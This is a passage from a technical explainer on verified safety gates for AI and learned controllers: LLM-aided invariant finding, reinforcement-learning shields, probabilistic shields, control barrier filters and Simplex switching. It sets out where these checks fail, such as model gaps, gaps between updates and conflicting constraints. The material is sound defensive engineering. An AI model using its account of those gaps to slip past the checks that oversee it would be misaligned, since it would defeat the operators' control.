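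A newer project verifies several of the parts that seL4's proof assumes are correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a 6,657-line kernel also used for teaching. Their proof covers the machine code, including the code that starts the system, and models a disk controller that writes directly to memory. It implies that arbitrary user code cannot corrupt the kernel's memory. However, once someone runs an unverified program in the kernel's sandbox, the theorem allows any output on the screen until the next restart.

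The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. It also uncovered one in the official description of the RISC-V processor, on which the proof relies. A proof can be valid for that description and still be wrong about the actual chip. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also point out that they proved only safety properties, so their theorem does not guarantee that the system ever responds or that one program cannot spy on another.

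### How people and programs find invariants

Checking a proposed invariant is usually much easier than finding one. A usable invariant must be inductive and strong enough to imply the spending cap. "Every amount is non-negative" meets only the first condition, and "spent ≤ 100" meets only the second. Furia and colleagues studied 21 algorithms and found that people often obtain an invariant by generalizing the result they want. In the division example, the desired result, "r is the correct remainder", is true only at the end, but the more general x = r + y·q is true throughout.

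No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program, so most automated tools guess and check. One component proposes a candidate, and another tests whether it is inductive and strong enough. The guesses may come from an unreliable source, because a sound checker rejects the bad ones. This makes the task well suited to language models, which often produce good ideas but make mistakes in the details.

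*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes an early experiment in which GPT-3.5 found correct invariants for 50.5 per cent of 106 C programs within 15 attempts, or 84.9 per cent with help such as feedback from the checker. In *Loop Invariant Generation*, Bharti and Jalote (2025) combined OpenAI's reasoning models with an automatic solver and solved all 133 tasks in a standard collection, of which the best earlier method had solved 107. The models needed only one or two proposals per task. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, measured success rates of at most 78 per cent for generating invariants and 16 per cent for repairing wrong ones. These studies used different programs and gave the models different amounts of help, so their percentages alone do not show a trend.

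Better feedback can make repair much more successful. In Li and colleagues' example with the unknown function, the model's first invariant lacked the condition j ≤ m + 1. When told only that the invariant was insufficient, the model proposed a worse one. Their tool, LORIS, instead prompts the model to explain step by step why the invariant should work, translates the steps into formulas, and checks each one. In this example, the check showed that the model had inferred j = m + 1 from j > m, which does not follow. After LORIS reported this error, the model added the missing condition. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs at least once in five runs and succeeded in 93.1 per cent of all runs. Without feedback, the same model solved only 305. In some of the remaining failures, the model weakened or deleted an invariant that it should have strengthened.

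Dividing the search into smaller problems also helps with systems that have many interacting parts. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm called IC3, which searches for one troublesome state at a time. In the spending example, it might find the state where spent and pending are both 60. It would then look for a condition that excludes this state without excluding any reachable one. "Spent + pending ≤ 100" excludes it and every other state where the total exceeds 100. In the paper's tool, a language model suggests such conditions and a checker filters them.

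They tested the tool on 29 protocols that let several computers coordinate their work. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 23 when it was asked for a complete invariant each time and told why its last attempt had failed. An older tool without a language model solved 26, and the combination solved all 29. In one protocol, the computers vote on whether to complete a transaction. The model alone ran out of time after 44 attempts. It kept including the condition that if the system cancels a transaction, somebody must have voted against it, which is false because a computer can vote in favour and then crash. The combined method needed 171 seconds and two calls to the model. It first found invariants for a small, fixed number of computers, and AI agents then did most of the work of proving that they hold for any number.

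Language models have also become much better at the steps in large proofs that don't involve invariants. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (February 2026), a language-model prover proved 341 of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs rule out memory errors for inputs of up to 64 megabytes and total about 180 million lines.

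A proof of that length is too long for anyone to read, so a much smaller program checks every step. People still have to read what the proof claims and how it describes the machine. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) presented 6.5 million lines of AI-written proofs about the software behind the messaging app Signal. These proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions being correct. Experts disagree about how far verification will scale, but making proofs easier to produce does not fix a wrong specification. If the definition of "spent" leaves out card payments, a correct proof of the $100 cap will not stop the agent from spending thousands by card.

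## Computing a shield for a reinforcement learner

The spending gate can always refuse a transfer, because refusing leaves the account as it was. A program that controls the water in a tank has no such option, because the level keeps changing whether the valve is open or closed. Once the tank is about to overflow, it may be too late for any action to help, so the gate has to block some actions well before they would cause a violation. A *shield* is a gate, computed from a model of the environment, that allows only actions after which the agent can still keep the system safe.

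Most research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect as much reward as possible. It can only find out what an unfamiliar action does by trying it, which may cause damage. Penalties do not prevent this, because the agent receives the penalty for a crash only after crashing. Even after training, nothing guarantees that the agent will never choose an unsafe action, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in their review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

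### Solving a game against the environment

To compute a shield, an engineer describes the situation as a game. In each round, the agent picks an action and the environment picks any outcome that the model permits. The agent wins if the system never enters an unsafe state. Treating the water as an opponent ensures that the result covers all of these outcomes, just as the spending proof covered every amount the AI might propose.

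A short procedure finds the states from which the agent can always win:

1. Start with all states that are not unsafe.
2. Remove every state in which no action is certain to lead back into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In the notation of the induction step, let W₀ be the set of states that are not unsafe. Each round then computes

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : ∃a ∈ A(s) ∀s′ ∈ T(s, a): s′ ∈ Wᵢ}

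The rounds end because there are finitely many states. The set W that remains is the *winning region*. In a state of W, the shield allows an action exactly when every possible outcome is also in W, so "the state is in W" is an inductive invariant of the shielded system. The computation requires only that each state in W have at least one action that preserves this invariant. The shield removes the actions that don't, so every action left to the agent preserves it.

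The shield also blocks only the actions it must. In a state removed in the first round, every action might lead to an unsafe state. In a state removed in the second round, every action might lead to an unsafe state or to one removed in the first, and so on. From any removed state, the environment's responses could therefore lead to a violation whatever the agent does.

### A small tank

Suppose a tank's water level is a whole number and a controller sets the valve once every two clock ticks. Over those two ticks, the level rises by 2 to 4 if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 2 if it is closed. The level never falls while the valve is open or rises while it is closed, so checking it at the end of each two-tick period is enough.

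Let levels 1 to 8 be safe. "Open" is certain to keep the level in this range from 4 or below, because 4 + 4 = 8. "Closed" is certain to keep it there from 3 or above, because 3 − 2 = 1. Every safe level has at least one such action, so the procedure removes none of them. The shield forces "open" at levels 1 and 2, forces "closed" from 5 up, and lets the learner choose at 3 and 4.

If only levels 1 to 5 are safe, the outcome is very different:

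| Round | Levels still in the set | Removed | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | "Open" could reach 6, and "closed" could reach 0 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3 and 4 | "Open" could pass 5, and "closed" could reach 2 |
| 3 | 1, 5 | 1 and 5 | From 1, "open" could reach 3 and "closed" could empty the tank; from 5, "closed" could reach 3 and "open" would pass 5 |

Nothing is left, so no shield exists. No controller, however intelligent, can be certain of keeping this tank between 1 and 5. A gate that checked only one choice ahead would not detect this. At level 3 it would allow "closed", since levels 1, 2 and 3 are all safe. But if the water then fell to 2, neither valve setting would be safe.

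With levels 1 to 6, a shield exists but leaves the learner nothing to decide. It forces "open" at 1 and 2 and "closed" at every other level.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields from ordinary control software into reinforcement learning. Its running example is a larger tank, which holds 100 litres of hot water. The agent has to learn how to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. This rule depends on the past, so each state of the game has to record the valve's recent settings as well as the water level. The game has 602 states. Its solution includes a rule that nobody wrote down, which forbids the agent from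 opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second could fill the tank.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

An engineer can attach a shield to a learner in two ways. A *pre-shield* gives the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the learner choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

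A pre-shield lets the agent make the final decision, but it requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that accept one. A post-shield works with any algorithm, including one that has finished learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

Replacing actions can mislead a learner, though. Suppose the agent proposes "open", the post-shield closes the valve instead, and a reward arrives. If the agent credits "open" with the reward, it learns something false about opening the valve. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing the agent for the unsafe proposal, or letting it credit "open", which is harmless as long as the shield keeps replacing "open" with "closed" in that state. With either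 of these methods, the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the post-shield takes the first safe one. This preserves more of the agent's preferences and lets it learn about several actions in one step.

Some algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, and they keep this guarantee with either kind of shield, because the environment and the shield together behave like a single, slightly different environment for the agent. The argument holds only if the agent can observe the shield's state where it matters and the shield always corrects actions in the same way.

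### What shielded learners did in experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings and computed those for which they give a time in two seconds or less:

- In two small grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions without hitting walls. In the smaller world it also had to avoid staying too long on a bomb, and in the larger one it had to avoid a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots ever incurred penalties for breaking these rules.
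- A simulated car had to drive around a block. Without a shield, it was still crashing at the end of training. With one, it never crashed and learned faster.
- In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out. The shield prevented every violation and made no difference to the score.
- In the hot-water tank, learners with and without a shield all found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

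The results also depended on how the shield was attached. In the larger grid world, the only robot that found the shortest path submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrections.

Könighofer and colleagues report a similar experiment with a delivery drone that had to avoid buildings and a second drone. They modeled the second drone as actively trying to collide with the first, so the shield's guarantee held however the second one flew. The shielded learner had no collisions, while the unshielded learner had many and took several times as long to reach about the same reward.

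Until recently, repeating such experiments required knowing a specialist modeling language and writing code to connect the shield to the learner. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a library that computes shields from within Python, the language of most machine-learning research. They also supply a set of grid worlds from which a program generates the model automatically. In one where an adversary patrols the grid, the shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while the unshielded agent was caught repeatedly throughout training.

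In many of these tests, the model describes the simulator exactly, so the absence of violations follows from the proof. The results are more informative about how a shield affects learning. An agent that cannot crash spends its attempts on the task, which helps most when rewards are rare. But a shield may also keep the agent out of states it would have learned from, and Könighofer and colleagues warn that this can slow learning.

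### Allowing a small risk

A drone in gusty wind may have no action that is certain to avoid every building. The procedure for the tank would then remove many states, possibly all of them. *Probabilistic shields* instead allow actions whose risk is small enough. An early paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), reports fewer violations and better performance than unshielded learning in Pac-Man and in a simulated warehouse with service robots.

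The model now has to include probabilities. Let P(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and let m(s′, k) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from s′ that any policy can achieve. For a horizon of h steps, the risk of an action is

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′, h − 1), summed over all s′

The shield allows the action if this risk is at most a threshold δ. The horizon might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Without a horizon, an unavoidable danger of even one in a million per step would add up to near certainty, and the shield would block every action. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, TempestPy allows only the least risky ones.

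Könighofer and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 per cent on a drone that the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing at each step. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With a threshold of 3 or 5 per cent, it still flew through the gap but kept slightly further from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield. With a threshold of zero, it flew around the buildings and earned less reward.

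TempestPy's test with slippery tiles beside lava used much stricter thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent. Both shielded agents fell into the lava only a few times during training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in.

### Why a limit on each step does not limit the whole run

The formula for risk assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after this one action, but the agent may not do so. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four decisions. At each one, action A is completely safe and action B has a 10 per cent chance of causing disaster. The probability of disaster over the whole run should not exceed 10 per cent.

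At the first decision, the shield allows B, because the agent could choose A from then on and the total risk would be exactly 10 per cent. If the agent survives, the shield makes the same calculation at the second decision and allows B again. For an agent that chooses B every time, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, over four decisions and about 88 per cent over twenty.

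A shield could remember the risks that the agent has already taken and allow B only once. But Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that memory does not solve the whole problem. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the kind of probabilistic model described above.) Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a deadly one, and the limit on the risk of death is 50 per cent. An agent that would take the deadly door in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to die. When a shield finds the agent at the deadly door in the left room, it has no record of what the agent would have done in the right one. Blocking the door interferes needlessly with an agent that would take only that deadly door, but allowing both deadly doors breaks the limit. For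 any limit strictly between 0 and 100 per cent, some small model creates this dilemma, so no shield can always be both safe and free of needless interference.

Limits on probability pose a difficulty similar to the one with secrecy. Such a limit is a condition on all possible runs together, but a shield observes only one run.

Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields that enforce the limit and allow as much as they can. Their online shield begins by allowing only the safest actions. After each attempt, it adds choices the agent tried to make, if the worst policy it would then allow is still within the limit. It must wait until the attempt is over because, if it updated at once, it would allow the deadly door in whichever room the agent entered, and an agent that always headed for that door would be certain to die. An offline version learns in the same way from records of earlier attempts.

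The table gives some of their results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. For each task, it lists the probability of disaster and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Drone delivery, limit 20% | Power management, limit 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.0% risk | 47.9% risk |
| No risk at all | 0% risk, 20.7% allowed | 0% risk, 77.1% allowed |
| Limit on each step | 24.0% risk, all allowed | 47.9% risk, all allowed |
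| Online | 16.0% risk, 53.8% allowed | 4.7% risk, 83.9% allowed |
| Offline | 20.0% risk, 65.6% allowed | 5.0% risk, 84.8% allowed |

In both tasks, the shield with a limit on each step had no effect. In some of the other tasks, it blocked as much as the shield that tolerates no risk.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take a different approach and make the remaining risk budget part of the state. The agent starts with a budget q, the highest probability of disaster that it may incur from then on. Along with each action, it declares a budget q(s′) for every state that might come next. The shield accepts the declaration only if the average of these budgets, weighted by probability, is at most the current one:

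Σ P(s, a, s′) · q(s′) ≤ q

A state's budget may not be lower than the smallest risk achievable from that state, which is 1 once disaster has happened. In the chain of decisions, an agent with a budget of 0.1 that chooses B uses all of it, because 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · q(s′) ≤ 0.1 only if q(s′) is 0. It then has to choose A for the rest of the run. In the two-room example, the agent has to divide its budget before the coin lands, so it can reserve enough for the deadly door in one room but not in both. Declaring this division gives the shield information that an ordinary shield lacks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the total risk stays within the starting budget during and after training, provided the model's probabilities are correct.

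### The size and accuracy of the model

The time needed to solve a safety game grows in proportion to its size, but games quickly become large as components are added. One tank with eight levels is trivial, but ten connected tanks have 8¹⁰ combined states, more than a billion. According to Könighofer and colleagues, the best current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. TempestPy stores every state separately, so it works only for small models.

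Engineers can often shrink the game by leaving out whatever does not affect safety. A shield against collisions needs the drone's position but not its destination or the air temperature. They may therefore be able to compute a shield for a task that is much too complicated for the same methods to solve.

A simplified model has to allow for everything the real environment might do. If the engineer is unsure whether the inflow can reach 2 or 3 litres a second, the model should permit 3. Each such allowance gives the imaginary opponent more moves, which leaves the learner with fewer safe ones. In the small tank with levels 1 to 8, if "open" could add up to 6 levels instead of 4, it would be safe only at levels 1 and 2, and the learner would no longer have a choice at 3 and 4.

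If the model leaves out something that can happen, the guarantee no longer applies. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, when the environment does something the model excludes, the game moves to a "paradise" state, which counts as a win for the agent. The shield therefore only has to work in environments that fit the model. If a burst pipe delivers 10 litres in a second, which the model excludes, the tank overflows without contradicting the theorem. Similarly, a shield can keep a car out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that the car's vision system recognizes a pedestrian.

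Alshiekh and colleagues consider a model unavoidable, because what is safe depends on what the environment will do next. Some newer methods replace part of the model with learned estimates of risk, so they are only as reliable as those estimates. Examples are *ProSh* (2025) and the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026).

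### Robots in continuous spaces

A robot's position, heading and speed vary continuously. An engineer can divide each of them into intervals, but 100 intervals for each of four quantities produce 100 million cells, and the analysis has to allow for the worst case anywhere inside each cell.

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) write rules directly about real numbers instead. Their robot measures distances with lidar, which sends out laser beams in a fixed set of directions. One rule forbids a right turn if any measured distance is too short for the turn, and another limits how far the robot may drive towards an obstacle. When the agent proposes an action that breaks a rule, the shield can look for the closest safe action.

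Rules that are sensible on their own may conflict and leave the robot with no permitted action. Before the shield is used, a program checks that for every possible set of measurements, some action satisfies all the rules. This property is called *realizability*. Testing is a poor substitute for this check. One version of the rules always left the robot a safe action in 500 test runs, but the check showed that in some situations it would not.

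Kim and colleagues attached the shield to five policies. Without it, four collided in 1 to 4 per cent of runs, and the fifth, which received no lidar data, collided in 78 per cent. Rules against collisions reduced all five collision rates to zero, but the fifth policy still reached its goal in 40 per cent of runs, because it often moved back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out. The researchers then added a rule against repeating the same action in nearly the same place within a certain time. This rule is a safety property because it has a time limit, and it made the robot try something else. The fifth policy's success rate rose to 47 per cent, and to 69 per cent when the shield also chose the closest safe action.

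With these additions, however, the fifth policy collided in about 1 per cent of runs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the lidar, which can miss an obstacle between two beams. More beams would help. The shield also finds replacement actions too slowly for real-time use, which they list as an open problem.

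## Building a barrier for vehicles and robots

The proof behind a shield goes from each state to every state that could come next. A moving car has no next state, because there is always another moment between any two. To prove an invariant for continuous motion, engineers therefore choose a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative everywhere else. They then check its rate of change to prove that h never falls below zero.

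A set of states is *forward invariant* if every run that starts in the set stays in it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the main test for this property to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that only the edge of the set needs checking. If the motion never points outwards there, no run can leave. The edge is where h = 0, so the test requires that h is not decreasing there.

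The theorem also requires that h have a non-zero slope at the edge. Without this condition, someone could describe a car's safe positions by d³ ≥ 0, where d is the distance to a wall. The rate of change of d³ is zero at the wall whatever the car's speed, so a car driving straight into the wall would pass the test.

Nagumo's condition gives a controller no guidance before it reaches the edge, where it may be too late to turn back. Some earlier methods therefore required that h never decrease anywhere. That is safe, but a car under this rule could never come closer to the edge than it already is. Ames and colleagues use a condition between these extremes:

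ḣ ≥ −α(h)

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = h. When h is 20, it may fall no faster than 20 per second, and when h is 1, no faster than 1 per second. Even if h always falls as fast as the condition permits, it follows h(0)·e⁻ᵗ, so it halves about every 0.7 seconds and never reaches zero.

A *control barrier function* is a function h for which every safe state has at least one available command that satisfies this condition. Similarly, every state in a shield's winning region has at least one available action that keeps the system in that region.

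### Changing the command as little as possible

A gate for continuous motion, usually called a *safety filter*, receives the command u_AI that the AI proposes and sends the motors the closest command that satisfies the barrier condition. At each moment it solves a small optimization problem:

minimize ½‖u − u_AI‖² over all commands u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here x is the current state. If the AI's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. In many models of vehicles and robots, doubling a force doubles its effect on the acceleration, so the condition is linear in u. The problem is then a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly. With a single barrier and no limits on u, a formula gives the answer directly.

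The guarantee holds for every command u_AI. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) lists learned controllers and human operators among the possible sources of the command. It also describes an ideal filter that would minimize the total change to the commands over the whole future. Nobody can build this filter for an unpredictable AI, because it would have to know the AI's later commands. A filter that makes the smallest change now may have to make a much larger one later.

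### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moves towards it at v metres per second. The AI chooses the acceleration a, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². The car must not hit the wall, so d must stay positive.

Setting h = d does not work because its rate of change, −v, does not contain a, so no command can affect whether the condition holds at that moment. At 20 m/s and 10 m from the wall, the condition is −20 ≥ −10, which is false however hard the car brakes. The problem is that the set d ≥ 0 includes cars that are certain to crash. Cohen, Molnar and Ames (2024), in *Safety-Critical Control for Autonomous Systems*, distinguish the *constraint set*, which contains every state that does not yet violate the requirement, from a safe set, in which a controller can keep the system.

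A car at speed v needs v²/(2 · 5) = v²/10 metres to stop. The function h = d − v²/10 is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Its rate of change is

ḣ = −v − (v/5)·a

Full braking, a = −5, makes this zero, so h stays constant during an emergency stop. Every state with h ≥ 0 therefore has a command that satisfies the barrier condition, and h is a control barrier function. With α(h) = h, the condition for a moving car becomes

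a ≤ 5(h/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 40 m, and the filter sets these limits:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 m | 40 | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If an AI always requested full throttle, the filter would slow the car more and more as it approached the wall. The filter might never change the commands of a careful AI that had already begun to brake at 70 m.

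The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α(h) = h/2, it would block acceleration at 80 m, and with α(h) = 2h, only at 50 m. All these choices are safe here because full braking satisfies the condition for any α. In other systems with limited actuators, a bad choice of α can leave the filter with no command that satisfies the condition. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a filter that multiplies α(h) by a factor and chooses the factor together with the command. Because α(0) = 0, the factor has no effect at the edge of the set, so the set remains invariant.

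If noise pushes the system slightly out of the safe set, the condition requires h to rise again, which is possible only if the actuators are strong enough. At 20 m/s and 39 m from the wall, for example, h is −1 and the filter would need braking of 5.25 m/s², which is more than this car's brakes can deliver.

### Why limited actuators make barriers hard to find

The car's barrier came from a school formula for stopping distance. Most machines have no such formula, and their weak motors can make much of the constraint set unsafe in ways that are hard to see. Wabersich and colleagues use the example of a motor that must keep an upright pendulum within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of vertical. The pendulum has a mass of 2 kg and a length of 1 m. The motor's torque is limited to 3 newton-metres, which can hold the pendulum against gravity only up to about 0.15 radians. If the pendulum is at rest at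 0.2 radians, it is still within the 0.3-radian limit, but it will fall whatever the motor does.

One popular method avoids the search for a new function by differentiating the original one until the command appears. For the car, the second derivative of d is −a. With the method's two constants set to 1, the condition is a ≤ d − 2v, and the car must start with v ≤ d. The method is sound if the car's braking is unlimited, but real brakes may not be strong enough. A car at 20 m/s and 20 m from the wall meets the starting condition, yet the filter then requires braking of 20 m/s², four times what the brakes can do.

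*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) shows how quickly barriers with realistic limits become complicated. In its simulation of cruise control, a car starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind another travelling at 10 m/s. The cruise control aims for 22 m/s but must keep a gap in metres of at least 1.8 times the car's speed in metres per second. The function h = D − 1.8v, where D is the gap and v is the car's speed, kept the distance safe, but the filter exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking. A new barrier limited both to a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. It also had to allow for the lead car braking, and its formula has different cases depending on which car would stop first. With this barrier, the car began to brake earlier and stayed within all the limits.

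The same paper treats lane keeping, where steering must keep the car within 0.9 m of the centre of its lane. The barrier has the same form, remaining distance minus speed²/(2 × maximum deceleration), but with distance, speed and deceleration measured sideways. The paper leaves open how to find such barriers for systems in general.

Computers can search for barriers, but Cohen and colleagues report that the standard methods become too slow as the number of quantities in the state grows. Neural networks can represent barriers for larger systems, but verifying that these barriers satisfy the condition is hard. Cohen and colleagues prefer to start from a simplified model. For example, an engineer might treat a drone as a point that can move at any chosen velocity, work out which velocities would keep it away from obstacles, and then prove that the drone's lower-level controller follows those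 velocities closely enough.

### When barriers conflict

A filter with several barriers needs one command that satisfies all their conditions. Such a command may not exist even if each condition can be satisfied on its own, as with Kim and colleagues' lidar rules.

*Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Yang and He, 2026) gives the example of a drone that must stay within 500 m of two radio stations 200 m apart. The drone is flying away from both at about 20 m/s and is nearing the limit. It can brake and accelerate north to stay in range of the northern station, or brake and accelerate south to stay in range of the southern one, but it can't accelerate in both directions at once. Half a second later, the ordinary filter would have taken it to a position where braking alone is too weak, so it could meet either station's condition but not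 both.

They address this by measuring how much choice the filter has left. For each possible command, they find the smallest amount by which it satisfies any of the conditions. The margin is the largest of these amounts across all commands. If it is negative, no command satisfies all the conditions. Their controller tries nine commands between the one closest to the command the AI proposed and the one that achieves this margin. It predicts the margin half a second ahead for each, then chooses the smallest change that keeps the margin large enough.

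In a simulated test, four drones had to reach a ship while staying at least 10 m apart and within 850 m of their assigned radio partners. When the ship was near, both the ordinary filter and the new controller completed the task from all 20 starting positions, and the new controller never intervened. With the ship about 11 per cent further away, the ordinary filter ran out of solutions after 32 to 32.5 seconds in all 20 runs. The new controller first changed a command after 30.5 to 31 seconds and completed every run. Looking half a second ahead was enough in these tests, but there is no proof that it always will be.

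Designers can also reserve some actuator strength for cases where two barriers require different actions. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) describes a method that designs each barrier as if the actuators were weaker than they are, so the filter can use the remaining strength in those cases.

### What happens between two updates

The proof assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a real computer reads the sensors, calculates a command and holds it until the next update. Suppose the car is standing half a metre from the wall and the filter runs every half second. Because v is 0, ḣ is 0 for every acceleration, so the filter accepts a request for 5 m/s². Over the next half second the car would travel 0.625 m, so it would hit the wall before the filter ran again. A continuous filter would also allow full acceleration at first,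 but it would brake before the car reached the wall.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, prove that a stricter condition at each update keeps the system safe between updates too. In one version, T is the time between updates and η is a limit on how strongly the fall of h can accelerate in that time. The condition is

ḣ ≥ −(γ/T)·h + ½·T·η

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The last term allows for the worst that could happen before the next update. For the car, if its acceleration is also limited to 5 m/s², η is 10. With γ = 1 and updates every half second, no command satisfies the condition when h is below 1.25 m, so the car loses the use of that distance. With updates every tenth of a second, it loses only 5 cm.

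*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves a weaker guarantee for the ordinary condition. If the errors from holding each command are small enough, the state may leave the original set but stays within a slightly larger one. If the designer can place that larger set entirely inside the constraint set, the system still satisfies its constraints.

In *Applied Safety Critical Control*, Gurriet (2020) tested the effect of the filter's update rate on a real Segway. He added a third wheel so it could only roll forwards and backwards, and required it to stay within 3 m of its starting point and below 3 m/s. The controller being filtered always commanded the largest permitted motor current, 20 amperes. Gurriet first computed a safe set for updates at least every 0.01 seconds. The filter kept the Segway inside this set at that rate, but not when it ran every 0.1 seconds.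 After he recomputed the set for 0.1 seconds, the Segway stayed inside at both rates.

He also tested what happens when the model is wrong. With the filter running 800 times a second and a safe set computed for a mass of 70 to 75 kg, the empty Segway stayed within its limits. With an extra 57 kg on board, it exceeded them. At some point the filter had no solution left, and the emergency braking that replaced it came too late. A set computed for 70 to 130 kg kept the Segway safe with and without the load.

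### Simplex: switching to a controller that people have verified

Engineers who already trust a simple controller can often avoid searching for a barrier. The *Simplex architecture*, which dates from the 1990s, combines an untrusted *advanced controller* with a verified *baseline controller*, and a verified *decision module* chooses which one controls the machine. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), this keeps the machine safe even if the advanced controller has bugs, which makes the architecture attractive for controllers that use machine learning. Crenshaw (2008) describes the approach in Lui Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, as a general technique for combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

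The proof depends on the set of *recoverable* states, from which the baseline controller keeps the machine safe forever. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a common rule for switching to that controller. The designer shrinks the set by the furthest the state could move in one time step, and the system switches as soon as the state is outside the smaller set.

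For the car, the baseline controller could brake as hard as possible, which makes every state with h ≥ 0 recoverable. Suppose the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at up to 5 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car could travel 2.025 m and reach 20.5 m/s before the next check, and it would then need 42.025 m to stop. The module must therefore switch to the baseline controller at any distance below 44.05 m. Until then the AI may use full throttle, whereas the barrier filter already forbids any acceleration at 60 m. The drawback is that the module intervenes with an emergency stop.

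The module must also decide when to return control to the AI. If it does so immediately, the AI may head straight back to the edge of the safe set. In Wabersich and colleagues' pendulum test, the backup controller took over for 0.01 seconds at a time, and the motor command jumped rapidly back and forth near that edge. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) warns that switching too often can make a system unstable even if it is stable under either controller alone. It therefore requires the backup controller to keep control for a minimum time.

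Aircraft use this idea too. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, has a fixed escape manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

A poor estimate of the recoverable set makes the decision module switch too late or much too early. In the pendulum test, the estimated set covered only a small part of the permitted angles and speeds. Some of the states it left out were unrecoverable, but other methods produced a larger safe set for the same motor.

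### Deriving the barrier from an escape manoeuvre

A simulation of the baseline controller can also produce a barrier, which allows gradual corrections in place of abrupt switches. Let ρ(x) measure how far state x is from violating the requirement, and let x(τ) be the state after τ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. Ames and colleagues define

h(x) = the lowest value of ρ(x(τ)) over all τ ≥ 0

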